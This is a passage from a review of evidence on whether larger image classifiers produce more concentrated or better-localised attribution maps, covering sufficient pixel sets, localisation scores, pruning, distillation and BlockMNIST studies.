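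Some of the comparisons hold the parameter count fixed and change only the training. DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, needed 7.7 patches after ordinary training. A version trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, a technique called distillation, needed 5.8. The distilled version again needed clearly fewer patches in repeat runs from three random starting points, reported in the appendix to *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms*. For ResNet-50, newer training methods, which alter the training images in more varied ways, lowered the figure from 7.3 to about 6.

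Jiang and colleagues also removed patches one at a time from each sufficient combination and counted how many of the smaller combinations kept at least half of the original confidence. Swin-T had about 7,300 of these per photograph, and ResNet-50 had about 300. They call networks like Swin-T "compositional" because many parts contribute to the answer and losing one lowers the confidence only slightly. ResNet-50 is more "disjunctive", meaning that it can recognise the object from any of several small combinations but loses confidence quickly when part of a combination is missing.

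Networks that needed fewer patches also tended to show more of the redundancy seen in the starfish photograph. Every network in the study that needed fewer than 6.5 patches had more than nine different sufficient combinations per photograph, while every network that needed more than 7 had fewer than nine. LeViT-256 needed the fewest patches and had the most combinations, at 12.6 per photograph.

To find out what made networks compositional, Jiang and colleagues retrained modified versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with different normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. Replacing layer normalisation, which rescales across channels, with batch normalisation, which treats each channel separately, cut the number of reduced combinations that kept half the confidence by almost 80%, but barely changed the size of the sufficient sets. With group normalisation, which also works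 across channels, the modified Swin-T needed 9.4 patches, compared with 7.2 under batch normalisation. The type of normalisation has almost nothing to do with model size, yet it can considerably change how much of the image a network needs.

The two studies seem to disagree about transformers, but they used different models, pretraining and tests. Transformers without distillation had the largest sets among Jiang and colleagues' networks, whereas Kelly and colleagues' transformers had smaller sets than ResNet and Inception. Jiang and colleagues required a set to keep 90% of the original confidence, which is usually stricter than Kelly and colleagues' requirement that the original class rank first. Kelly and colleagues object that keeping 90% of the confidence doesn't guarantee the original classification, which is true when the network was unsure to begin with.

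The number of patches a network needs also depends on what fills the missing parts of the image. According to the appendix, Swin-T needed more patches than ResNet-50 when the missing parts were blurred (8.0 against 7.3), but fewer when they were grey (7.0 against 7.7). Because changing the fill can reverse the order of two networks, Kelly and colleagues' ranking needs repeating with a fill other than a constant value.

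### Heatmaps judged by eye

Several applied papers also describe the heatmaps of larger or stronger networks as more focused, usually based on a few pictures. Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from single images, because for each of their networks they could find photographs on which it used any given strategy. The differences between networks became clear only over thousands of images.

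Añez, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection*, trained ResNet-50 and two smaller networks, EfficientNetB0 and MobileNetV3-Small, to classify mammograms. They judged ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps the most coherent, EfficientNetB0's slightly more diffuse, and MobileNetV3-Small's more weakly localised. Their figure shows the mammograms of one patient. However, they reverse the order of the two smaller networks in their discussion, where they write that MobileNetV3-Small consistently focused on breast tissue and lesions while EfficientNetB0 was less localised.

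The networks also differed in accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 90% of the test images correctly, while the smaller networks classified 40% and 42% correctly, on a task with three classes. The smaller networks had hardly learned the task, so their diffuse maps may reflect failed training rather than small size. A fairer comparison would use a small network that classified mammograms about as accurately as ResNet-50.

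In *Comparative analysis of convolutional neural networks and transformer architectures for breast cancer* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the gap in accuracy is much smaller. The researchers trained 14 networks on microscope images of breast tissue and compared their heatmaps by eye. They found that the heatmaps of the best performers, including ResNet-50, RegNet and ConvNeXt, were concentrated on diseased tissue, while those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, were scattered. AlexNet was 95.9% accurate at telling benign from malignant tissue, and the other three were 98.3% to 99.2% accurate.

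This doesn't support the claim, because the newer networks are not consistently larger. AlexNet has 61 million parameters, more than twice as many as ResNet-50 and 12 times as many as RegNet, which has 5.1 million. Yuan and colleagues arranged the networks by date and saw the maps improve over time, so their pictures suggest an advantage for newer designs, not larger ones. They describe the vision transformers as focusing on the key lesions while also taking in "broader contextual information". These transformers include GigaPath, the largest network in the study at 1.1 billion parameters.

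## Do larger models concentrate on the right regions?

A network may need only a few pixels and still use the wrong ones, as when the classifiers that Kelly and colleagues tested mistook a grey fox for a hyena. So part (b) of the claim, that larger models concentrate on the informative regions, needs a separate test. Cedro and Chlebus checked whether the attribution maps of models of different sizes fall inside regions that people have outlined, and found no consistent benefit from size.

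### Models, images and masks

The researchers trained seven convolutional networks from scratch: ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers (11 to 43 million parameters) and DenseNets with 121, 169 and 201 layers (7 to 18 million). They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on CheXpert (about 224,000 chest X-rays), and two vision transformers pretrained on more than 14 million photographs. The transformers were ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, and ViT-L/16, with 303 million.

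Each model learned three two-class tasks. Two used chest X-rays, one to detect COVID-19 and the other a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). The third used the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection of cat and dog photographs. All three collections include masks showing the infected area, the pneumothorax or the animal. The average mask covers 18.1% of a COVID-19 X-ray, 29.7% of a pet photograph and only 1.4% of a pneumothorax X-ray.

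This design avoids several problems of the 15-model comparison of pixel sets. Every model took 224 by 224 pixel greyscale images, and all the networks that were trained from scratch used the same training recipe, so those within a family differ mainly in depth. The researchers also trained every model three times on each task, from different random seeds, for a total of 99 runs.

For each run they drew 200 test images and made maps with five attribution methods: gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, GradientSHAP and Feature Permutation. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over several random baselines and adds noise to the input. Feature Permutation divides the image into 196 square patches, swaps the contents of one patch between images and records how much the model's performance changes.

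### Scoring the overlap

The first of the two scores is Relevance Rank Accuracy (RRA), which comes from the CLEVR-XAI benchmark of artificial scenes. If the mask $GT$ contains $K$ pixels, take the $K$ pixels with the highest attribution, $P_K$, and count how many lie inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap GT|}{K}$$

For a mask of 1,000 pixels, an RRA of 0.4 means that 400 of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels fall inside it. A random ranking again has an average RRA equal to the mask's share of the image, so 0.4 is weak for a mask that covers a third of the image and excellent for one that covers 1%.

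RRA depends only on how the pixels rank by score. Squaring every score in a map with no negative values would make the map much more concentrated but leave its RRA unchanged. The study therefore provides evidence on part (b) but little evidence on part (a), which is about how concentrated a map is, regardless of where.

Cedro and Chlebus introduced the second score, Dual-Polarity Precision (DPP), to take account of signs. Positive attribution is evidence for the class and should fall inside the mask. Negative attribution is evidence against it and should fall outside. With $R^+$ and $R^-$ as the sizes of the positive and negative scores, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

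$$\mathrm{DPP} = \frac12\left(\frac{\sum_{p \in GT} R^+(p)}{\sum_{p} R^+(p)} + \frac{\sum_{p \notin GT} R^-(p)}{\sum_{p} R^-(p)}\right).$$

For methods that produce both signs, DPP is about 0.5 for random attribution, but also for some well-localised maps. Suppose a map places equal amounts of positive and negative attribution inside the mask and none outside. The first fraction is 1 and the second is 0, so the DPP is 0.5, the same as for a map that scatters both signs over the whole image. Gradient maps often mix signs from one pixel to the next, so DPP is a poor measure of where their attribution falls. In the study, gradient saliency (which apparently kept its signs here), Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP scored between 0.495 and 0.504 for every model on every task. The researchers acknowledge that the score hardly discriminates for these methods.

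Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so its second fraction is 0 and its DPP can't exceed 0.5. The study gives 0 as the baseline for such methods, but a uniform map would score half the mask's share of the image, or about 0.15 on the pets. The two transformers scored 0.155 and 0.158 there, barely better than uniform.

### Ninety comparisons

The table shows the RRA for two of the five methods, as percentages. The last row gives the random level.

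| Model | COVID-19, saliency | COVID-19, Grad-CAM | Pets, saliency | Pets, Grad-CAM | Pneumothorax, saliency | Pneumothorax, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 28.3 | 25.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 29.0 | 21.9 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.8 | 22.9 | 33.1 | 37.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 28.6 | 25.3 | 34.5 | 41.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.3 | 22.1 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
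| DenseNet-169 | 29.6 | 28.5 | 35.1 | 40.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-201 | 26.5 | 32.3 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 27.8 | 20.3 | 32.0 | 31.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Random ranking | 18.1 | 18.1 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the maps beat a random ranking, though often not by much. A random ranking is also a weak baseline, because a map that highlighted the middle of every picture would probably beat it too, at least for pets, which people tend to photograph near the centre.

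Cedro and Chlebus tested the effect of size 90 times, once for each combination of three model families, three tasks, five methods and two scores. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant difference in 48. In another 11, the largest model in the family scored highest, and in the remaining 31, a smaller model matched or beat it. The effects were mostly negligible to small. Among the ResNets and DenseNets, the choice of model never accounted for more than about 5% of the variation in the ranked scores.

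The 31 tests aren't evidence that smaller models localise better. There are four ResNets, so if size made no difference, a smaller one would still come first three times out of four. Across the 42 significant tests, picking winners at random would put the largest model first about 14 times. It actually came first 11 times and tied for first in a few more, which is close to chance.

The 11 wins are also weaker evidence than they seem. Six are DPP scores for gradient methods, with margins of at most 0.004. In three of those six, ViT-L/16 scored slightly below 0.5 and won only because ViT-B/16 scored slightly lower. The other five wins are for Grad-CAM.

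The most favourable result for part (b) is the DenseNets' Grad-CAM score on COVID-19 X-rays, which rises with depth from 22.1% to 32.3%. However, the scores varied by 4 or 5 points between seeds, and the statistical tests treat 600 images as separate observations even though the scores came from only three trained networks per architecture. The trend also disappears with a different method or task. DenseNet-201, the deepest of the three, scored lowest under gradient saliency on the same X-rays and under Grad-CAM on the pets.

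The study is a less than ideal test of size because ResNet-18 already reached an AUC of 0.99 on the COVID-19 task and 0.98 on the pets. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Accuracy therefore can't explain any difference in the maps, but the larger networks also had almost no room to improve. On a task with a thousand classes, where extra parameters do raise accuracy, they might also change the maps. Cedro and Chlebus caution that multi-class problems may behave differently.

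### Good classifiers, poor overlap

The pneumothorax task was harder. AUC ranged from 0.77 for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch to 0.87 for DenseNet-201 and the pretrained ResNet-50. But RRA never exceeded 0.033 for any model or method, so on average at least 96% of the top-ranked pixels lay outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may depend on confounds or imaging artefacts. For example, a chest tube inserted to treat the condition would indicate the diagnosis without being part of the marked region.

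The near-zero pneumothorax scores are partly due to the small size of the masks. Relative to chance, some of the pneumothorax maps did better than the best pet maps. DenseNet-121's saliency maps scored 0.033 on pneumothorax, more than twice the roughly 0.014 expected from a random ranking. The best pet score, 0.458 for Grad-CAM on the pretrained ResNet-50, was only about one and a half times the random level.

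Small masks also make the scores very sensitive to resolution. The average pneumothorax mask covers 709 pixels, while one cell of a convolutional network's 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid covers 1,024. A map could be bright in the right part of the lung and still score poorly because its peak falls just beside the mask. To find out whether the classifiers ignored the pneumothorax, the researchers would have to cover the marked area and measure how far the AUC fell.

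The larger models did no better. ViT-L/16, the largest in the study, had a lower AUC than ResNet-18 (0.80 versus 0.86), and its saliency maps overlapped less with the masks.

### Does pretraining help?

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Cedro and Chlebus compared the pretrained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 with versions trained from scratch in 60 tests. There was no significant difference in 30 tests, the pretrained version scored better in 15, and the version trained from scratch scored as well or better in the other 15.

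A third of these tests use the CheXpert-pretrained DenseNet on the COVID-19 and pet tasks, where it never met the convergence criterion. Without those tests, the results are still evenly balanced. Of the remaining 40, 24 show no difference, and the other 16 split evenly.

The average hides some sizeable effects in opposite directions. On the pets, ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's Grad-CAM score from 37.3% to 45.8%, a larger gain than any from adding layers on that task. This may be because ImageNet includes many dog breeds. On the pneumothorax X-rays, pretraining on other chest X-rays cut DenseNet-121's saliency score from 3.3% to 1.4%, roughly the random level, while its AUC stayed at 0.86. The effect of pretraining therefore seems to depend on how well the pretraining images match those in the task, but not in any simple way.

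Pretraining did make the maps depend more on what the network had learned. When the researchers reset the weights in ten random layers of the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the new saliency maps still had an average correlation of about 0.15 with the old ones. For the pretrained version, the correlation was almost zero. They found a similar but smaller difference between ResNet-18 (0.21) and ResNet-101 (0.11), even though ten layers are a much smaller part of the deeper network. But of the two transformers, the larger one's saliency maps changed less. A map that stays the same after the weights are reset can't reflect what the network learned, so a faithful map has to pass this check, but passing doesn't show that the map highlights the right region.

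### Evidence outside the mask

Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that clinically relevant context may lie outside their masks, like the leaf beneath the butterfly. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, includes another example. The model answered correctly, but its map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas the human attention map highlighted the players. The overlap score was negative, although court lines are good evidence of which sport is being played.

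*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared maps with human attention on a much larger set of networks. It used ClickMe, a collection of maps in which people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that matter for recognising the object. It found that as accuracy rose beyond that of DenseNet-121, the networks' maps agreed less with the human ones. More accurate ImageNet models are usually larger, so this is some evidence against part (b), but the comparison ranked networks by accuracy, not parameter count.

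Agreement with people can also change a great deal without any change in network size. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a network trained with a different loss function whose saliency maps matched human attention better than those of more than 100 other networks. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), fine-tuning a vision transformer on records of where people looked brought its maps closer to human attention on all five measures. A control model trained on the same records, but paired with the wrong images, matched people less well. These results cover only how closely the maps match human attention, so they don't show whether a network that disagrees with people is using a bad shortcut or a good clue that people overlooked.

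### Accurate on 5% of the pixels

A small set of pixels may have little to do with the object, as an older experiment shows. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until only 5% of the pixels, about 51, remained.

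A ResNet-18 that was 95.2% accurate on the full photographs was 94.8% accurate on these remnants without retraining. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than guessing. Four people classifying the same kind of remnants were right only 19.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that make no sense to people.

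On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels tended to lie along the borders of the image and outside the object. For a pizza, the pixels traced the plate and the table behind it, and for a giant panda they included the bamboo. A map of such pixels would be highly concentrated but would score badly on localisation.

The researchers argue that the remnants contain real statistical patterns and are not just a quirk of overconfident networks. They support this with new networks trained only on the remnants. Inception v3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet images reduced to 10% of their pixels, compared with 77.5% on full images. This evidence is less conclusive than the accuracy suggests, because the procedure keeps the pixels that best support the first network's prediction. The positions of those pixels may reveal the prediction, and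 a new network could learn to identify the class from them.

Which pixels suffice also varies between networks with the same capacity. Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet-18's remnants to another ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, and the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. Averaging the outputs of five ResNet-18s multiplied the number of parameters by five and raised the accuracy, but the ensemble needed more pixels than its members, presumably because they use different ones. This is the opposite of what claim (a) predicts, although an ensemble isn't the same as a single large network.

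Within each network, the sufficient sets were smaller for misclassified photographs than for correctly classified ones. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse, perhaps because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence and not just the same top class. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024), which builds on this line of work, also links higher accuracy to predictions based on more evidence.

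A later result casts doubt on whether such sets reveal what a network normally uses. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) used a gradient-based search to find pixels that were sufficient for vision transformers to predict randomly chosen classes. For every image and class it tried, it found a sparse set of pixels that gave the random class more than 90% confidence. If a sparse set of pixels from a photograph of a dog can make a network predict "teapot", then finding a set that makes it predict "dog" is weak evidence that those pixels produced the original answer. The search works like an adversarial attack, which looks for any input that yields the desired output. Border pixels that suffice for "pizza" may therefore reflect the search as much as how the network normally classifies images.

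### A block with no information

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduces BlockMNIST, a dataset built so that the location of the evidence in each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. Either block is equally likely to be on top.

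The networks Shah and colleagues trained were 99.99% accurate, and almost none of the networks' predictions changed when the researchers blanked out the null block. Even so, the gradient saliency maps highlighted both blocks. Five other methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, had the same problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. For a ResNet-18, it sometimes highlighted only the null block, so the map was concentrated on a region that carries no information about the class.

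This seems to happen because the digit can appear in either place. When the researchers fixed the digit at the top of every image, the gradient maps of the standard networks highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. They call the original effect "feature leakage", because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. The gradient does reflect sensitivity, since drawing a digit in the null block might well change the output. It misleads only if we read it as showing where the evidence is in this image.

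They also proved a version of this for a simplified dataset. Each input is a row of $d$ blocks containing faint noise $\eta g_i$, and one block $j$, chosen at random from the first half, also contains a fixed pattern $u$ multiplied by the label $y = \pm 1$:

$$x = [\,\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ yu + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_d\,]$$

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. If the noise is small enough, at least one classifier that separates the classes by the largest possible margin has a gradient of the same nonzero size on every block in the first half, no matter which block contains the pattern. Its gradient is zero on the second half. Earlier theory shows that if training such a network converges, it leads to a maximum-margin classifier.

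The researchers tested this on inputs made of ten single-number blocks, using a network with a hidden layer of 10,000 units. The network could have represented a function whose gradient picks out the one informative block in each input, which a linear model can't do because its gradient is the same for every input. But after standard training, both models were 100% accurate and spread their attribution evenly over the same five blocks, so a large increase in capacity did not concentrate the map in this small example. The same network did pick out the right block after adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed inputs.

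For real photographs, Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by gradient and trained new networks on either the top-ranked pixels, which are the brightest in a saliency map, or the bottom-ranked ones. If bright pixels carry more information, the networks trained on them should be more accurate. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, training on the bottom-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy whenever the researchers kept less than 40% of the pixels. In such cases, a saliency map that became more concentrated on its brightest pixels could be concentrating on the less informative ones. But the result varied with the network and the images. For a small fully connected network on photographs of house numbers, the brighter pixels were more useful.

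Researchers have since used BlockMNIST to test methods for repairing networks. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) both use it to measure reliance on irrelevant features. In the 2026 paper, the standard network was 99.17% accurate, but its Integrated Gradients maps still leaked into the null block. Yang and colleagues then edited the weights of selected layers, using a single image with the null block cleaned up as a guide. This cut their measure of leakage by about a third, from 3.60 to 2.42, while accuracy fell only slightly, to 99.03%, and the number of parameters didn't change.

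## When do smaller networks give the more concentrated maps?

Networks of different sizes usually differ in design too, so it is hard to tell whether size explains a difference in their maps. Two techniques for producing smaller networks avoid part of this problem. Pruning deletes connections from a network by fixing their weights at zero. Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Both reduce the parameter count while the task stays the same, so if claim (a) is right, the smaller networks should have more diffuse maps. Several studies found more concentrated maps instead, at least for light pruning.

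### Pruning a ResNet-18

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Contrary to the capacity argument, they expected pruning to produce more focused maps by removing redundant pathways and forcing the network to rely on a smaller set of essential features.

They trained the network, deleted the smallest weights across all its layers, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and trained again. They repeated this cycle and examined networks with 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights removed. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, compared with 84.2% for the full network, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of any difference in the maps.

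The Gini index rose with pruning until about 10% for gradient saliency and about 20% for Integrated Gradients, then levelled off. By eye, the Integrated Gradients maps for pictures of a church, a springer spaniel and a parachute looked sharper up to about 30% pruning and noisier at 50% to 70%. Suwal and colleagues link this noise to a fall in the Gini index, but they also describe the index as reaching a plateau, so it is unclear how much concentration the maps lost under heavy pruning.

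To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, filled the gaps using neighbouring values, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. A steeper fall suggests that the network depends on the pixels the map scored highest. For gradient saliency, faithfulness scores were best at 20% pruning. For Integrated Gradients, they barely changed up to 20% and were best at 50% to 70%, where the maps looked noisiest.

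Fragility could also distort the faithfulness scores. If heavy pruning makes a network more fragile, its accuracy will fall faster whichever pixels are removed. Testing each network on images with pixels removed in random order would show how much of the steeper fall comes from fragility.

Heavy pruning also changed what the network had learned. For the parachute class, the researchers extracted the network's most influential visual concepts, such as brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. These concepts stayed mostly intact up to 20% pruning. From 30% they were increasingly mixed with unrelated textures and water scenes, and by 70% most were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had hardly changed.

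### Does the result hold for other networks?

*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, also found that pruning made gradient-based maps more concentrated and more faithful, in classifiers of American and German traffic signs. The images are low-resolution, and many networks have far more parameters than they need to classify them.

One possible reason is that unimportant parts of a network add background noise to its maps. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) removed the neurons that mattered least for a single image and recomputed the gradient map. The unpruned network's map highlighted many background areas, which faded as pruning increased. Beyond 80% pruning, important features disappeared as well. The method produces a better map for one image, not a smaller classifier, but it shows how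 removing neurons could make a map more concentrated.

The evidence is more mixed for localisation. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned four ImageNet classifiers and measured how much of their attribution fell inside outlined objects. Accuracy and localisation both improved at a "sweet spot" of 15% pruning for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. Swin, a vision transformer, had only a partial sweet spot at 50%, because one of its scores got worse. ViT-B/32, another transformer, had none, and its Integrated Gradients maps localised objects less well as pruning increased.

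For the two ResNets, localisation held steady or improved even when heavy pruning reduced accuracy. But results for individual images could still be badly wrong. The full ResNet-50 classified a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon, and its map highlighted the fish's body. With more pruning, the prediction changed to a chameleon and then a Komodo dragon, while the map shifted towards the scales and the pattern of a net, which look a little like reptile skin.

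Cassano and colleagues also summarise earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, Grad-CAM maps moved from the object to the background as pruning increased. In another, which scored interpretability from the network's internal workings, the amount of pruning made no significant difference. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, likewise found that pruning ResNet-50 didn't reduce its interpretability until accuracy began to fall, after more than 80% of the weights had been removed. They measured how well the network's internal units matched concepts that people recognise, so their result doesn't show whether its attribution maps became more concentrated.

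### A digit classifier with 5% of its weights

Kumar (2025), in *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, pruned much smaller networks. Each distinguished two handwritten digits and had a single hidden layer of 2 to 64 units. The hardest pair, 4 and 9, needed at least 12 units for reliable results.

For a 24-unit network on this pair, Kumar deleted 95% of the weights at once, without retraining. The gradient saliency map kept its pattern. For a correctly classified 4, the maps from both the full and pruned networks highlighted the vertical stem and the crossbar.

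This is roughly what the mathematics predicts. If $w_{ji}$ is the weight from pixel $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, the derivative of the network's raw score $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} v_j\, w_{ji},$$

where the active units are those whose ReLU passes on a positive value. Deleting the smallest weights mostly removes small terms from this sum, so the brightest pixels should stay bright.

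The Gini index may well have risen even though the pattern looked the same. The full network has about 18,800 weights connecting 784 pixels to 24 units. Pruning leaves about 940 of them, or 1.2 per pixel. Even if these were scattered at random, about 30% of the pixels would have no connection left and would score exactly zero. Kumar compared the maps by eye, without measuring their concentration, and didn't include maps from networks with different numbers of hidden units.

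### What a pruned network inherits

A pruned network differs from one that was small from the start of training. Kumar's pruned classifier is an extreme case, since the full network learned all of its remaining weights. Cassano and colleagues also kept the learned weights, and resumed training from them after each round of pruning. Their heavily pruned networks had therefore trained for much longer than the originals, which could affect the maps too.

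Suwal and colleagues reset the weights on ImageNette, but kept only the connections that had large weights in the trained full network. The choice of connections therefore still carries information about what the full network had learned.

Capacity also poorly explains why the Gini index of the gradient maps had already peaked by the time 10% of the weights were pruned. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so about 10 million remained, surely enough to represent almost any function that matters for ten classes of photographs. If reduced capacity were making the maps more concentrated, we would expect the effect to keep growing as the network lost another 60% of its weights.

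Pruning provides good evidence against one version of the capacity argument, which is that small networks give diffuse maps because they can't represent functions with concentrated ones. If a pruned network gives a concentrated map and keeps its accuracy, then a network of that size can represent such a function, at least on tasks as easy as ImageNette.

But a large network might still be better at finding that function during training. Kumar suggests something similar, because networks that started with more hidden units classified damaged images more accurately. When a 7 by 7 patch of the digit was missing, the average F1 score was 0.862 for the 64-unit networks and 0.847 for the 24-unit networks (F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms). The extra units may help training find a more robust solution, even if most of the weights are unnecessary afterwards.

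Researchers could separate the effect of size from the effect of inherited connections by comparing three networks with the same number of weights: one pruned in the usual way, one with randomly chosen connections, and one that is narrower. All three would train from scratch with the same recipe. If they all gave more concentrated maps than the full network, smaller size would be the likely reason. If only the conventionally pruned network did, the reason would probably be the connections it inherited. Pruning before training, which *Smaller is Better* describes alongside the usual kind, is a partial version of this test because no trained network guides the choice of connections.

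### Teachers and students

Distillation has a similar problem because the student learns from the larger network's outputs. But the student can have a completely different architecture, and researchers can train the same student without a teacher for comparison.

In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) trained MobileNetV3-small students of 2.5 million parameters with a ResNet-50 teacher of about 25 million. The students learned 50 ImageNet classes from a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's output probabilities. The researchers tried five mixtures, from true labels only to teacher only, and trained five students on each. The teacher was 81.5% accurate, and the students' average accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 84.4% across the mixtures.

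The study used four versions of Grad-CAM and measured faithfulness and localisation, but not concentration. The teacher's maps localised objects better than the students' maps and did better on one of the two faithfulness scores, but much worse on the other. Among the students, those trained without a teacher generally scored best, and those trained on a mixture localised objects worst.

This gives part (b) of the claim some support, because the teacher, with ten times the parameters, localised objects better than the students. But the teacher had trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, while the students saw about 65,000 images from 50 classes, and the broader training could explain the teacher's advantage.

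Wilfling and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Termritthikun and colleagues (2023), which compared the maps of teacher and student networks by eye and concluded that the students' maps were more compact. *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes the same pattern in its chest X-ray examples, where the teacher's maps covered broad areas of the lung associated with infection and the student's were more localised. The paper calls the student's maps more refined, but when an infection affects much of the lung, the teacher's broader map may be more complete.

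Distillation can also change a student network's maps without changing the network's size. In *Knowledge distillation-based rapid identification of Ligustici Rhizoma et Radix decoction piece varieties*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained MobileNetV2, which has 2.23 million parameters with or without distillation, to recognise slices of six similar medicinal plants. Learning from three larger networks raised its accuracy from 89.3% to 99.7%. The researchers report that its Grad-CAM maps also became more focused on useful features and largely overlapped with the teachers' maps.

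This resembles the earlier result for DeiT-S, a transformer that needed fewer patches after distillation. The evidence here is weaker because Hu and colleagues rely on example heatmaps, and their figure shows the teacher and the distilled student but not the original MobileNetV2. The ten-point gain in accuracy also makes it hard to tell whether distillation had any separate effect on the maps.

### A shallow network against ResNet-50

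In some comparisons between unrelated architectures, the smaller network also gives the more concentrated maps. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) compared CBR-LargeT, a five-layer convolutional network, with several ResNets, all trained from random starting weights, on chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans. CBR-LargeT and ResNet-50 were about equally accurate on ordinary images, at 96.4% and 96.9% on the chest X-rays, for example.

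In the examples shown, CBR-LargeT's saliency maps were concentrated on the regions of interest, while ResNet-50's were spread over areas unrelated to the disease. The two networks had similar accuracy, so this comparison is fairer than the mammography study in which the small networks had hardly learned the task. However, it still depends on a few heatmaps judged by eye.

It is also unclear how much smaller CBR-LargeT is, if at all. Rodriguez and colleagues call it the least complex network, and it has the fewest layers, but they don't give parameter counts. Its large filters and the layer widths they describe imply about 8.5 million weights, while a standard ResNet-50 has about 25 million. However, the other ResNets in the study have 8, 20 and 32 layers, depths typical of a slim version of the design that has well under a million parameters. If the researchers built their ResNet-50 the same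 way, it was smaller than CBR-LargeT.

CBR-LargeT withstood adversarial attacks that slightly changed the images far better than ResNet-50 did. Under one attack on the chest X-rays, CBR-LargeT was still 88.4% accurate, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 0.8%. The researchers suggest that CBR-LargeT had learned features that small changes can't easily disrupt and that better match what people consider relevant.

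After adversarial training, ResNet-50's maps were concentrated, while those of the eight-layer ResNet-8 were scattered. The small network was now ResNet-8 instead of CBR-LargeT, so this isn't a strict reversal of the earlier pattern. Still, adversarial training made ResNet-50's maps more focused without changing its parameter count.

### Sparse activations and a broad heatmap

The gap in size is clearer in *Deep learning-based diagnosis of temporomandibular joint osteoarthritis using whole-body bone scans*, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect arthritis in the jaw joint. Their VGG16-Lite has 288,929 parameters, while the VGG16 it is based on has 17.92 million. On scans of the head and neck, the smaller network did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.88.

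The researchers drew Grad-CAM maps for three scans that both networks had correctly classified as arthritis. Both networks' maps highlighted an area near the joint, but the small network's were more localised. The activation maps, the internal feature maps from which Grad-CAM builds its heatmap, seemed to show the opposite. In the large network, 92.86% of their values were zero, compared with 46.80% in the small one. Lee and colleagues took this to mean that the large network had the more localised focus.

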